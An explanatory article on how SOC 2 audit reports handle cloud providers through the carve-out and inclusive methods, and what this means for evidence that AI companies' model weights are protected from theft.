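# How AI companies' SOC 2 reports treat their cloud providers: the carve-out and inclusive methods

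## How a SOC 2 report works and why rented clouds matter for model weights

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls a company uses to keep a system secure. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a background check on a new employee, a quarterly review of who can still log in, or a lock on the server room. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants, sets the rules for SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a supplier with their data. OpenAI offers one to customers through its *Trust Portal*, and Anthropic lists SOC 2 among the credentials for its commercial products.

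The SOC 2 report grew out of outsourcing. A company that hands its payroll or data storage to a supplier remains responsible for the work but often cannot watch the supplier do it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), customers had often asked accountants to extend an older kind of report, meant for controls over financial reporting, to cover other matters. Suppliers could publish lists of their controls, but there were no common criteria for what an adequate description had to contain. The AICPA responded with a report that had fixed criteria and an opinion from an outside accounting firm. In the AICPA's terms, the supplier is the service organization, its customer is a user entity, and the accounting firm is the service auditor. In the reports discussed here, the service organization is usually an AI company.

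### Who writes what

A SOC 2 report contains management's description of the company's system, management's written assertion about it, and an auditor's report on both, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The description covers the service, the machines, software, people and data behind it, and the controls that protect it. The assertion is a short formal statement that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough. The auditor gives an opinion on those same points.

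METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is one example. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published it in full on its website. The thirteen-page description covers the platform on which METR runs its tests, the cloud services that platform uses, a staff of about thirty, and rules such as a three-day limit for removing a departing employee's access. In the one-page assertion, management confirms these things "to the best of our knowledge and belief". Insight Assurance, the accounting firm that examined METR, explains its work and conclusions in about three pages.

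Management also decides what the auditor examines by setting the system's boundary, choosing the categories of criteria and stating the controls. METR put its production platform inside the boundary and left out developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. OpenAI defines its scope by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex among the products its SOC 2 report covers. Customers can use this list to check whether the report covers the service they buy, but not whether the boundary includes every place the underlying model is stored, such as the training cluster or a backup copy. To find that out, they need the report's description of the system.

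### One date, or a stretch of time

There are two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls as of a single date. METR's is a Type 1 report as of August 1, 2025. The auditor considered whether controls such as the three-day rule for departing staff would work if people followed them. The opinion does not cover whether people did follow them, and the auditor judged the design suitable only "if its controls operated effectively as of that date".

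In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period and describes each test and its result. For a quarterly access review, the auditor might ask for the records of the reviews and check that someone acted on them. If a control fails a test, the auditor notes an exception. The Type 2 report of QuesTek (2026), on the company's ICMD digital platform, ends with management's responses to the exceptions the auditor found. An auditor who notes exceptions can still give a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, because the auditor vouches for the controls only "in all material respects". A reader who stops at the opinion can therefore miss failures that the auditor recorded many pages later.

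The length of the period a SOC 2 report covers affects how much the auditor can test. In three months, a quarterly control operates about once and an annual control may not operate at all, so the auditor has little or nothing to test for either. Management chooses the period, and when SOC 2 was new the Journal of Accountancy noted that no generally accepted minimum existed. The report of Windsor Group AG (2026) covers three months, while QuesTek's covers twelve. OpenAI went from a six-month report, for the first half of 2025, to one that runs from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. A customer who opens OpenAI's newest report in December 2026 will find evidence that is at least five months old, and auditors expressly warn against projecting their conclusions into the future.

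### Who may read it

The AICPA restricts the use of SOC 2 reports to people who know enough about the system to interpret them: the company itself, customers and prospective customers, business partners, regulators and the practitioners who serve them. The Journal of Accountancy explains that other readers might misunderstand the contents. In practice, companies put the reports behind a login and a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI shows its latest report only to authenticated users. Salesforce gives access to OpenAI's materials through its *SOC 2 Report* page, which opens with terms that bind both the visitor and the visitor's employer. Anyone can download METR's report, but it also has a clause limiting it to specified parties.

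Everyone else is served by SOC 3, a shorter report for general use. The auditor still gives an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed description of tests and results. In the SOC 3 report of OVHcloud, a cloud provider, for example, the auditor examined management's assertion that controls were effective throughout 2025. A SOC 3 report can confirm that an examination took place and how it came out, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which controls the auditor tested or how many failed.

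Because of this restriction, the companies with the most valuable AI models keep their SOC 2 reports behind a login, so outsiders have to learn how these reports work from the ones that smaller organizations have published.

### What counts as good enough

An auditor uses two sets of criteria in a SOC 2 examination. The description criteria (DC 200) cover what management must disclose about the system, and the trust services criteria cover the controls. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2017) groups the trust services criteria into the five categories in its title. The security criteria, numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2, are common to all five categories, and the other categories add their own. METR's report covers only security, while OpenAI's covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether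 a system processes data completely and correctly.

The criteria are broad. CC6.4, for example, requires the company to restrict physical access to data centers, backup media storage and other sensitive places to authorized people "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA adds "points of focus" that illustrate what a criterion involves, but the auditor doesn't have to check that a company addresses each one, so two companies can meet CC6.4 with controls of quite different strength.

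The AICPA explains that a company's "objectives" in a SOC 2 examination are its service commitments and system requirements. Service commitments are the promises management makes to customers in contracts, service agreements or public statements. System requirements are what the system must do to keep those promises and to comply with laws and industry guidelines. METR's commitments include limits on user access, regular vulnerability scans and the encryption of customer data.

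This makes it harder to tell from a SOC 2 report whether an AI company's model is protected. Customers mainly want a promise that the company will protect their own data, such as their prompts and uploaded files, but the model belongs to the company. The criteria allow a report to cover the model, because security includes preventing the theft of information and the AICPA expressly mentions trade secrets and intellectual property under confidentiality. However, management doesn't have to make any commitment about the model. If the commitments concern only customer data, an auditor can properly find that the controls meet them without having asked whether the model is safe from theft. Many of the same controls will protect both, but the reader has to work out from the description how far they do so.

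The auditor concludes only that the controls provide "reasonable assurance" that the company meets its commitments. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and accountants attach no percentage to it. METR's auditor notes that any system of internal control has limits, including human error and the circumvention of controls. Circumvention matters for model weights because a determined thief would try it.

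The opinion is also only as reliable as the examination behind it. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, and that it will act against members who failed to follow professional standards. The allegations are unproven, but they are a reason to check who signed a report.

### What a thief gets from model weights

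The weights of an AI model are numbers that training adjusts from arbitrary starting values, over months and on thousands of chips, until the model performs well. RAND, a US research institute, defines them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights are data, so anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware and software can run the model.

Stealing a frontier model spares the thief the expense of training one, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The agenda also warns that a rival state could erase years of technological disadvantage through such a theft. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy could serve the model to its own customers at negligible extra cost.

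A thief could also misuse the weights, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but anyone who has the weights can undo much of that with further training. Other safeguards, such as monitoring users and closing their accounts, run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to openly released weights, except that the thief may have no mitigations in place and no reputation to lose.

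The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though a theft by a competent spy would not become public. More recently, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed a report that both companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed attackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that both companies stand at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for the security of weights. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state's hackers. Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. However, Anthropic's own risk report of August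 2026 says its safeguards do not cover attacks by nation-states using chains of previously unknown software flaws.

Both companies have SOC 2 Type 2 reports. This is not a contradiction, because RAND's scale ranks security by the strength of the attacker it can withstand, and a SOC 2 examination does not. A company can keep every promise it made to its customers and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

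### A file on someone else's machines

AI companies rent much of the hardware their models run on. An earlier version of Anthropic's subprocessor list, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, names Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as cloud infrastructure for all products. Renting exposes a model's weights most when the model is serving customers. Training tends to take place on purpose-built clusters whose configuration the operators control closely. *CloakLM* describes how serving customers spreads the model over rented chips and shared data centers in many places, while the same weights stay in use across millions of requests.

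Suppose a company has a model with 500 billion weights and stores each in two bytes. The resulting one-terabyte file fits on an ordinary external disk. The company encrypts the file and puts it in a storage account at a cloud provider. When it needs capacity, it rents machines with accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A program on those machines fetches the file over the provider's network and loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs.

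The AI company controls part of this chain. It decides which employees and programs may read the weights file, reviews the code that loads it and keeps logs of access. The provider controls the rest, including the building's guards, the technicians who replace broken disks and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's. The company can choose settings and read the contract, but it cannot walk into the data center or inspect that software. If an intruder takes over the software and can read the accelerators' memory, the company's quarterly reviews of its access lists will not protect the weights.

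METR hosts its platform on AWS, which makes AWS a subservice organization, a supplier whose controls are necessary alongside METR's own. Management can include such a supplier's controls in the examination (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). METR left them out. In METR's report, the auditor states that the examination did not include AWS's services and makes the favorable opinion conditional on AWS having applied the controls that METR assumed. A Type 2 report is still subject to this condition. In Windsor Group AG's, management asserts that its controls worked for the whole three months, provided that the assumed controls at its suppliers and customers worked too.

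For an AI company that stores its model weights on rented machines, that condition covers the building, the hardware and the software beneath the company's own. If the auditor gives a clean opinion but the examination excluded the cloud provider, what has anyone shown about how well the weights are protected?

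## When a cloud provider counts as a subservice organization

An AI company has many suppliers, from the firm that cleans its offices to the cloud provider that runs its model. In a SOC 2 report, management must identify which of them are subservice organizations and disclose what those organizations do, but it doesn't have to account for every supplier separately. The AICPA's 2022 guide to SOC 2 examinations, as quoted by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, defines a subservice organization as a vendor whose controls are necessary, in combination with the company's own, to provide reasonable assurance that the company achieved its service commitments and system requirements.

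Whether a supplier counts as a subservice organization depends on whether the company relies on the supplier's controls, not on whether it could do without the supplier. An AI company cannot run for long without electricity, yet Schellman's *The Difference Between Subservice Organizations and Vendors* (2022) lists utility companies among ordinary vendors. A data center operator is a subservice organization because its customers cannot guard the building themselves and have to rely on the operator's guards and locks. *Subservice Organization Management* (Archibald and Ditto, 2023) defines the term more loosely, as a vendor whose controls and operational health affect the client's operations. That definition could include the power company, so it is too broad for deciding what belongs in a SOC 2 report.

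Whether a supplier counts as a subservice organization also depends on the company's commitments to its customers, so the same supplier can be a subservice organization for one company and an ordinary vendor for another. Suppose an AI company trains its models on one rented cluster and serves customers from a second. It has promised customers only that it will protect their data. If the training cluster never holds customer data, a theft from that cluster would not break the promise. Management could then leave the cluster's operator out of the report, even though the operator's machines hold a complete copy of the model weights.

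Accounting firms turn the definition into checklists that differ slightly. Schellman counts a supplier as a subservice organization if its controls are necessary or if customers need a description of its services to understand the system. Schneider Downs adds a third condition, that a contract obliges the supplier to carry out certain controls. One of the firm's articles appears to require all three conditions, while another joins them with an "and" and an "or". The AICPA's definition includes only the necessity of the controls, so the other conditions are better read as signs of reliance. A company whose contract doesn't oblige the provider to carry out controls still relies on the provider's locks, but has less recourse if they fail.

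KSM, another accounting firm, calls the language of the AICPA's guidance "very subjective". The auditor may help classify a supplier, but according to Schneider Downs, management makes the decision.

### What CC9.2 requires for every vendor

An ordinary vendor can still put a company at risk, so criterion CC9.2 requires the company to assess and manage "risks associated with vendors and business partners". The AICPA's points of focus give examples of how to do this. The company sets out what a vendor will supply, who is responsible for what and which rules the vendor must follow. It periodically assesses the vendor's performance and the risks it poses, puts someone in charge of the relationship, and has procedures for resolving problems and ending the contract. If the report covers confidentiality, the company also obtains confidentiality commitments from vendors with access to confidential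 information and checks that they comply.

The AICPA added points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). One addition concerns vulnerabilities that arise from using vendors and other third parties, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

CC9.2 applies to subservice organizations too, but Cohen & Co, also an accounting firm, warns that a typical vendor management program isn't quite enough for these suppliers. The company must also check that the controls it relies on are in place. The easiest way is to obtain the supplier's own SOC report. If there is none, Cohen & Co suggests asking the supplier's management detailed questions, reading its internal reports or visiting its site.

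An auditor who tests CC9.2 at an AI company examines how the company oversees its vendors. For a cloud provider, the evidence might be a record that an employee read the provider's latest report and followed up on the exceptions in it. That record can be complete even when the provider's controls are failing. A good result on CC9.2 is therefore evidence that the company supervises its cloud provider, but only indirect evidence that the provider is secure.

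### Applying the test to an AI company's suppliers

A hyperscaler that rents out virtual machines is the easiest provider to classify as a subservice organization. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) describes its infrastructure as facilities, network, hardware and software such as the host operating system and the virtualization software, which lets several customers share one physical machine. An AI company on AWS cannot meet CC6.4, the criterion on physical access, without AWS's guards and locks. It also needs AWS's virtualization software to keep other customers away from its data. Schneider Downs gives AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as typical examples of subservice organizations for this reason.

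A company might argue that encryption keeps its cloud provider from counting as a subservice organization. If it encrypts a backup of the weights before uploading it and keeps the key elsewhere, a thief at the provider gets only encrypted data, so the provider's controls matter much less for secrecy. They still matter for availability, since an intruder could delete the file. The argument fails altogether once the model is serving customers, because accelerators ordinarily work on decrypted weights.

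The same test applies to smaller clouds that specialize in GPUs. Some of these providers rent out whole physical machines with no virtualization layer, so the customer runs more of the software itself. The AI company relies on such a provider for less, but still depends on it to control who enters the building, protect the machines' firmware from tampering and erase the disks between customers.

Finding evidence may be the harder problem with a small provider. For a supplier with no SOC report, Schneider Downs suggests questionnaires or regular meetings. Archibald and Ditto point out that SOC 2 reports can be costly and say that lacking one is not reason enough to end a relationship. They propose that the two companies agree on a list of minimum controls. These approaches are reasonable for many suppliers, but a questionnaire records only what a supplier says about itself, which is weak evidence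 when the supplier's machines hold the weights of a frontier model.

It is less clear whether a data center landlord counts as a subservice organization. Digital Realty's SOC 2 report for 2023 describes eighteen sites in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt, where the company provides suites or cabinets, physical security, heating and cooling, fire protection and power. Management expressly excludes network services such as internet access, and the system does not include tenants' own servers. A tenant that relies on Digital Realty's guards and badge readers needs those controls to meet CC6.4, the criterion for physical access, so Digital Realty is its subservice organization.

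An AI company might lease an empty building and hire its own guards, so that the landlord supplies only cooling, fire protection and backup power. If the company's SOC 2 report covers only security, the landlord is probably an ordinary vendor, because a power cut doesn't let anyone copy data. If management chooses to cover availability too, the landlord becomes a subservice organization, because criterion A1.2 calls for environmental protections and recovery infrastructure, which makes the landlord's generators necessary controls.

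According to Schneider Downs, a vendor that analyzes a company's activity logs and warns it of suspicious events is a subservice organization, because the vendor performs the monitoring control. If the vendor only produces summary reports for the company's own staff to review, it is an ordinary vendor. Schellman makes the same distinction.

The distinction between a vendor and a subservice organization is less clear than it looks, however, because a reviewer can only catch what is in the summary. If the vendor's software drops the one event that shows someone copying the weights, even a careful review will miss it, so the company still depends on the vendor to collect the logs completely.

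An identity service, which checks employees' passwords and second factors at login, is easier to classify. It is usually a subservice organization because the AI company decides who may open the weights file but relies on the service to enforce that decision. An intruder who could forge logins at the service would get past the company's access lists. If the company instead runs identity software on its own machines, it performs the control itself, and the software seller is a vendor. Schellman suggests asking software sellers for a SOC for Supply Chain report, a related AICPA report on the controls behind a product.

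Schellman also counts a firm that destroys data or hardware as a subservice organization if the audited company needs the firm's services to keep a promise to purge data. An AI company that has promised to delete customers' files would need such a firm for the disks that held them. The promise would not cover retired disks that held only model weights.

### Suppliers of suppliers

A cloud provider may rent data center space and rely on the landlord to control physical access. In its own SOC 2 report, the cloud provider is the service organization and the landlord may be its subservice organization. The AI company usually has no contract with the landlord and may not know who it is. The AICPA's points of focus for CC9.2 extend the risk assessment to vendors' own vendors, but the AI company can hardly assess the landlord without information from the cloud provider.

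Microsoft's SOC 2 report on Azure for the year to September 2024 lists data center sites in cities including Toronto and Tokyo, and gives "N/A" for subservice providers. This implies that Microsoft identified no supplier whose controls it needed alongside its own, though it may still have leased some of the buildings. A cloud provider that leases a site but provides its own guards, locks and cameras can reasonably treat the landlord as an ordinary vendor, especially if it also runs its own backup power. Readers have to check management's description of physical security to learn who controls access to the sites.

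If the landlord's controls are necessary, the AI company's report can depend on the cloud provider's report, which in turn depends on the landlord's, for evidence that a single door is locked. An AI company that reads only its cloud provider's report may find that the provider has made assumptions about its landlord's controls, just as the AI company did about the provider's.

### When the cloud sells the model itself

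Large cloud providers can also sell an AI company's model to their own customers, through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The customer then has an account with the cloud provider and sends requests to the provider's service, so the provider is the service organization and the customer should consult the provider's SOC 2 report.

Customers can use OpenAI's models directly or through Microsoft's Azure. Salesforce's compliance site has a page for a "SOC 2 Report - Azure OpenAI" and another for OpenAI's own materials. The terms for the Azure page describe its documents as Microsoft's confidential information. OpenAI's report covers the wrong company's controls for a customer who uses the models through Azure.

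The AI company's role also changes, depending on who runs the model. If the AI company delivers a copy that the cloud provider's staff then run, it performs no controls over that copy after delivery and is probably an ordinary vendor to the cloud provider. If the AI company's engineers keep operating the model inside the cloud provider's service, the cloud provider may need the AI company's controls, and the AI company could become the subservice organization.

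Both examinations can easily miss the copy of the weights in the cloud provider's service. The AI company's management can leave that copy out by drawing the system boundary around the company's own products. The cloud provider's report covers the service, but the commitments in it are to the service's customers, not to the AI company. The cloud provider has presumably promised the AI company by contract to protect the model, but its auditor has no reason to judge the controls against that promise unless the provider's management includes it among the commitments for the examination.

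AWS's 2024 report lists Bedrock among the services in scope, but management adds that the foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) Bedrock offers, from Amazon and other AI companies, "are not included in the design of the controls". This could mean only that AWS takes no responsibility for how the models were built or how they behave, or, more broadly, that AWS did not design the controls with protecting the models in mind.

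The narrow reading seems more likely, since AWS's general controls over buildings, hardware and staff presumably also apply to the servers that hold the models. Even so, a reader could not cite the report as evidence that the auditor examined the protection of the weights in Bedrock. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announces newer reports, which cover 188 services for April 2025 to March 2026. Anyone relying on the wording about foundation models should check it in the current version.

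Google Cloud publishes a table of the services that its certifications and reports cover. The July 16, 2026 version lists both Generative AI on Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as in scope for SOC reports. Readers may have to search under both names. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in May 2026 that Google had replaced references to Vertex AI products with Gemini Enterprise ones in its Maps Platform terms.

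A tick in Google's table shows only that a service is in scope. To judge the risk to another developer's weights, a reader would need to know whether Google holds a copy, who has the decryption keys, and which employees or programs can access the machines while the model runs. The same questions apply to Bedrock and Foundry. The AI company is in the best position to ask them because it can require answers before handing over the model.

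### Developers that own their cloud

Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run their own models on their own clouds. Whether such a developer has a subservice organization then depends on how much of the company management defines as the service organization. The AICPA allows the trust services criteria to apply to an entire entity or to a subsidiary, division or operating unit. If the service organization is the whole company, its data center division is not a vendor, and any of the division's controls that the service needs are the company's own. If the service organization is a subsidiary that develops AI, a sister company that runs the data centers can be its subservice organization. Cohen & Co gives units of one parent company as an example of when management might use the inclusive method, which is otherwise rare.

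The controls can still be covered in separate reports. Google's table lists the Gemini app with Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs, and the developer services with Google Cloud. All are in scope for Google's SOC reports, but the table is only an index to those reports. Someone who wants evidence about the Gemini app should check whether the report on it also describes the data centers the app runs in and, if not, find the Google report that does.

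A SOC 2 examination doesn't automatically cover an AI company's model weights, even if the company owns the cloud. AWS's statement about foundation models in Bedrock applies both to Amazon's own models and to other companies' models.

Meta and xAI also run large data centers of their own. When a developer owns the building and employs the guards, no supplier can provide a report on physical security, so the evidence has to come from the developer. If the developer uses a site only to train its models, it may have no customer who would ask for a SOC 2 report on that site.

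### Which clouds Anthropic uses

To apply the test to an AI company, a reader first has to know who its suppliers are. In April 2026 Texas certified Anthropic's Claude under its program for cloud services. The service description in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise and the Claude API in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment" but names no cloud provider. A production environment can consist entirely of rented machines, but a Texas agency that reads only this document could easily assume that Anthropic's auditor had examined everything, including the data centers.

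The July 6, 2026 version of Anthropic's subprocessor list, kept by ConductAtlas, includes Google Cloud, AWS and Azure. A customer with access to Anthropic's SOC 2 report can compare this list with the subservice organizations in the report. If one of the three is missing from the report, the customer can ask whether management left that cloud outside the system boundary or decided that its controls were unnecessary.

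The subprocessor list is weaker evidence about where the weights are. A subprocessor is a supplier that handles personal data on a company's behalf. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic does not specify how it distributes data across the three clouds, so one of them could be on the list because it stores records of conversations while the model runs elsewhere. A cluster that Anthropic used only for training could hold a complete copy of the weights and never appear on the list, because no customer's personal data would reach it. A customer who wants to know where the weights are stored has to ask Anthropic.

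## The carve-out and inclusive methods

Once management identifies its cloud provider as a subservice organization, it must choose how the SOC 2 report will treat the provider's controls. Under the carve-out method, management describes the provider's service but not the provider's controls, and the auditor does not test them. Under the inclusive method, management describes the provider's relevant controls alongside its own. The auditor tests both sets and covers both in the opinion.

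Under either method, management must disclose the services of every subservice organization, as Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use* (2022) points out, so management can't use the carve-out method to hide a supplier. The inclusive method covers only the supplier's controls that are relevant to the services the company uses. If an AI company rents accelerators from AWS in Oregon, an inclusive report would cover the AWS controls that protect those machines, but not the guards at a data center in Frankfurt that the company never uses.

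### One company and one cloud

Suppose a company called Halden sells access to a language model and runs everything on one provider, Brandt Cloud. Halden has promised customers that it will keep their data secure, and its Type 2 report covers calendar year 2026. Halden's engineers approve access to the production accounts, review code and watch the logs. Brandt's staff guard the data centers, destroy failed disks and maintain the virtualization software.

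If Halden carves Brandt out, DC 7, the description criterion on subservice organizations, requires Halden to describe Brandt's service, list the trust services criteria that Brandt's controls are supposed to meet, and state the types of controls it assumes Brandt operates. These assumed controls are called complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs). For CC6.4, the criterion on physical access, Halden might write that Brandt restricts entry to its data centers to authorized people, but it doesn't have to explain how Brandt does this.

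Halden has no data center of its own, but it still has to describe how it meets CC6.4 through Brandt. *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), by the accounting firm Moss Adams, explains that a criterion stays relevant even if a third party does everything needed to meet it, so Halden can't mark CC6.4 "not applicable".

Only Halden's management signs an assertion, and the auditor tests only Halden's controls. Those controls include Halden's checks on Brandt, such as an employee's review of Brandt's SOC report. According to Schneider Downs, the description must include these checks, and the auditor must decide whether they are appropriate.

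Without its standard references to the criteria and to customers' own controls, the deciding sentence of the opinion would read roughly like this:

> Halden's controls operated effectively throughout 2026 to provide reasonable assurance that Halden met its service commitments and system requirements, if the controls that Halden assumed at Brandt Cloud also operated effectively throughout that period.

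If Halden uses the inclusive method, DC 7 requires it to describe in more detail the Brandt controls it needs, the relevant parts of Brandt's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, and which portions of the system belong to Brandt. Instead of the general statement about authorized people, Halden might write that technicians need a badge and a fingerprint to enter a data hall, and that Brandt cancels a technician's badge within a day of their departure.

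Brandt's management signs a second assertion, which appears in the report after Halden's. To test the badge rule, the auditor picks a sample of technicians who left during the year and compares their last working days with Brandt's badge records. The results go into the same part of the report as the tests of Halden's controls. The deciding sentence no longer depends on an assumption about Brandt:

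> The controls at Halden and Brandt Cloud operated effectively throughout 2026 to provide reasonable assurance that Halden met its service commitments and system requirements.

The methods differ most when something goes wrong at the provider. Suppose Brandt left the badges of two of 25 departed technicians active for a month. In an inclusive report, Halden's customers would see this exception, and the auditor would have to decide whether it was serious enough to warrant a qualified opinion. In a carve-out report, the auditor could give Halden a clean opinion without knowing about the badges. A customer would find out only from Brandt's own report, and only if Brandt's auditor had tested the same rule and sampled those technicians.

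Even under the inclusive method, the auditor judges Brandt's controls only against Halden's commitments, which cover customer data but not the model weights.

The inclusive method can also leave a supplier's own suppliers outside the tests. Linford & Co, another accounting firm, notes that the description must address any relevant subservice organizations that the supplier uses. Halden would have to include or carve out any landlord who controls the doors of Brandt's buildings.

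### How the rules developed

Both methods are older than SOC 2 and the commercial cloud. They come from reports under SAS 70, an AICPA standard from 1992 on outsourced work that affects customers' financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has kept an interpretation from that period, *AI 18*, in its own rules. *AI 18* defines both methods and lets the service organization choose between them, using the example of a bank trust department that pays another company to process its data.

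An auditor who follows the interpretation may have to give a qualified or adverse opinion if the bank does not disclose a significant processor, but the bank ordinarily doesn't have to name it. Omitting the name would be a serious gap in a modern carve-out report, because a customer needs to know who the cloud provider is to look up its report.

In the interpretation's sample carve-out paragraph, the auditor says that the examination "did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization". The auditor's conclusion on design holds only if customers apply certain controls, but the auditor sets no such condition for the processor. Readers can tell that the auditor left the processor out, but not which of the processor's controls the bank was relying on.

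The AICPA addressed this in SSAE 18, an attestation standard it issued in 2016. Companies already had to describe what their subservice organizations did and whether the report included them, according to Schellman's *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World*. SSAE 18 also required them to describe the CSOCs. That rule applied to SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

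The AICPA brought the same approach to SOC 2 through the 2018 description criteria. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), the nine criteria apply to examinations of periods ending after December 15, 2018. One of them, DC 7, sets out what management must disclose under each method.

In 2022 the AICPA revised its guidance on applying the description criteria but left the criteria unchanged. According to Moss Adams' *Unpacking the AICPA's Updated SOC 2 Guide* (2022), the updated guide for auditors gives advice on distinguishing vendors from subservice organizations. A later Moss Adams article adds that management should disclose how it assesses and reduces the risks from subservice organizations, and which parts of the risk assessment third parties carry out. This gives readers of a carve-out report somewhat more information, although it is still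 the company's account of its supplier.

The AICPA has not changed these rules since, but it is now revising them. *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), by Tevora, a firm that performs SOC examinations, confirms that the 2018 description criteria and the 2017 trust services criteria were still current in August 2026. In October the AICPA published a draft of new trust services criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. Umesh lists points of focus in the draft on AI governance, data poisoning, prompt manipulation and the management of training data, but none on the theft of model weights.

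A month later, on November 17, 2026, the AICPA asked for comments on a proposal more important for the carve-out method, an update of the description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). DC 7 is one of those criteria, so any change to what management must disclose about a carved-out cloud provider would probably come from this update. Until the AICPA adopts new criteria, the 2018 version of DC 7 applies.

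The AICPA is also revising its attestation standards, which govern how auditors gather and weigh evidence in every kind of examination. *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), by the compliance vendor Bright Defense, gives a proposed starting date of June 15, 2029. The drafts would strengthen requirements for evidence and risk assessment but wouldn't change the trust services criteria.

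### What the supplier has to agree to

A company can carve out a supplier without asking permission, but an inclusive report requires the supplier's active help. Schneider Downs therefore advises management to choose a method before the reporting period begins and to consider the risk that the supplier will refuse.

In the example, Brandt's managers would have to help write the description and sign the assertion that appears in Halden's report. They would also have to sign a letter of representations to Halden's auditor. The AICPA's *Illustrative Management Representation Letter* (2022) explains that auditors must request such a letter from the party responsible for the subject of the examination. In the letter, managers typically confirm that they have given the auditor all relevant information and disclosed the control failures and security incidents they know of. A cloud provider's lawyers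 may well hesitate to let the company make such statements to an accounting firm that a customer chose.

The auditor also needs enough access to carry out every required test, according to Linford & Co, which warns that negotiating this access can be slow and difficult if the two companies did not agree on it in advance. Brandt might have to hand over badge logs, staff lists and records of software changes, many of which also concern other customers' machines.

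Under the older interpretation, an auditor using the inclusive method could test the service organization's controls over its supplier instead of going to the supplier. This could work for a bank that checks its processor's output every day, but Halden has hardly any control over what Brandt's technicians do. Linford & Co expects the auditor of an inclusive SOC report to test the supplier's own controls.

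The PCAOB says an auditor should recognize that the supplier is generally not the client, and should determine whether they can get the evidence and the representation letter. If Brandt will not sign an assertion, Halden cannot use the inclusive method and has to carve Brandt out.

Finally, the auditor has to be independent of both companies. Independence rules restrict, among other things, owning shares in a company under examination. A member of the audit team who owned Brandt shares could work on a carve-out report for Halden but ordinarily not on an inclusive one. This requirement could be difficult to meet with hyperscalers, because many people own shares in Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet and some large accounting firms have commercial partnerships with cloud providers.

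The auditor might also want help from an outside specialist, such as an expert on AI chip firmware. Bright Defense reports that a new AICPA definition excludes external specialists from the "attest engagement team" for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The auditor would still have to consider whether the specialist was objective.

A company with several suppliers can choose a different method for each. Suppose Halden also rents machines from a small GPU cloud that has no SOC report. Halden could use the inclusive method for the small provider and carve out Brandt. The auditor's opinion would then rest on tests at the small provider and on assumptions about Brandt. If each provider held a full copy of the model, good test results at the small provider would not show whether Brandt's copy was safe. Customers therefore need to check which method applies to each supplier.

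Schellman reports that organizations rarely choose the inclusive method, and that those that do usually have a smaller supplier without a SOC report. This suggests that companies use the method mainly to fill a gap in the evidence, not because a supplier holds something especially valuable.

### The case for carving out a hyperscaler

In the AICPA's separate examination of a company's entire cybersecurity program, management is responsible for all the controls, including those that third parties perform, according to a comparison of SOC examinations appended to a 2022 written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. Excluding suppliers therefore isn't inevitable, and a company that carves out AWS, Azure or Google Cloud in its SOC 2 report should have reasons for doing so. It can usually argue that the provider already has its own audit, that repeating the tests for thousands of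 customers would be wasteful, that the provider will not admit every customer's auditor, and that readers can obtain the provider's report.

All three hyperscalers have their own SOC audits, and Schellman gives this as the main reason its clients carve out suppliers. It is a good reason when the company relies on the same controls as the provider's other customers. If the provider's auditor has already tested the guards at a data center, Halden's auditor would gain little by testing them again.

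However, a cloud provider's audit may not cover everything an AI company uses. A cluster that the provider builds to one company's specifications may have equipment and procedures that no other customer uses, and the provider's general report may not describe them.

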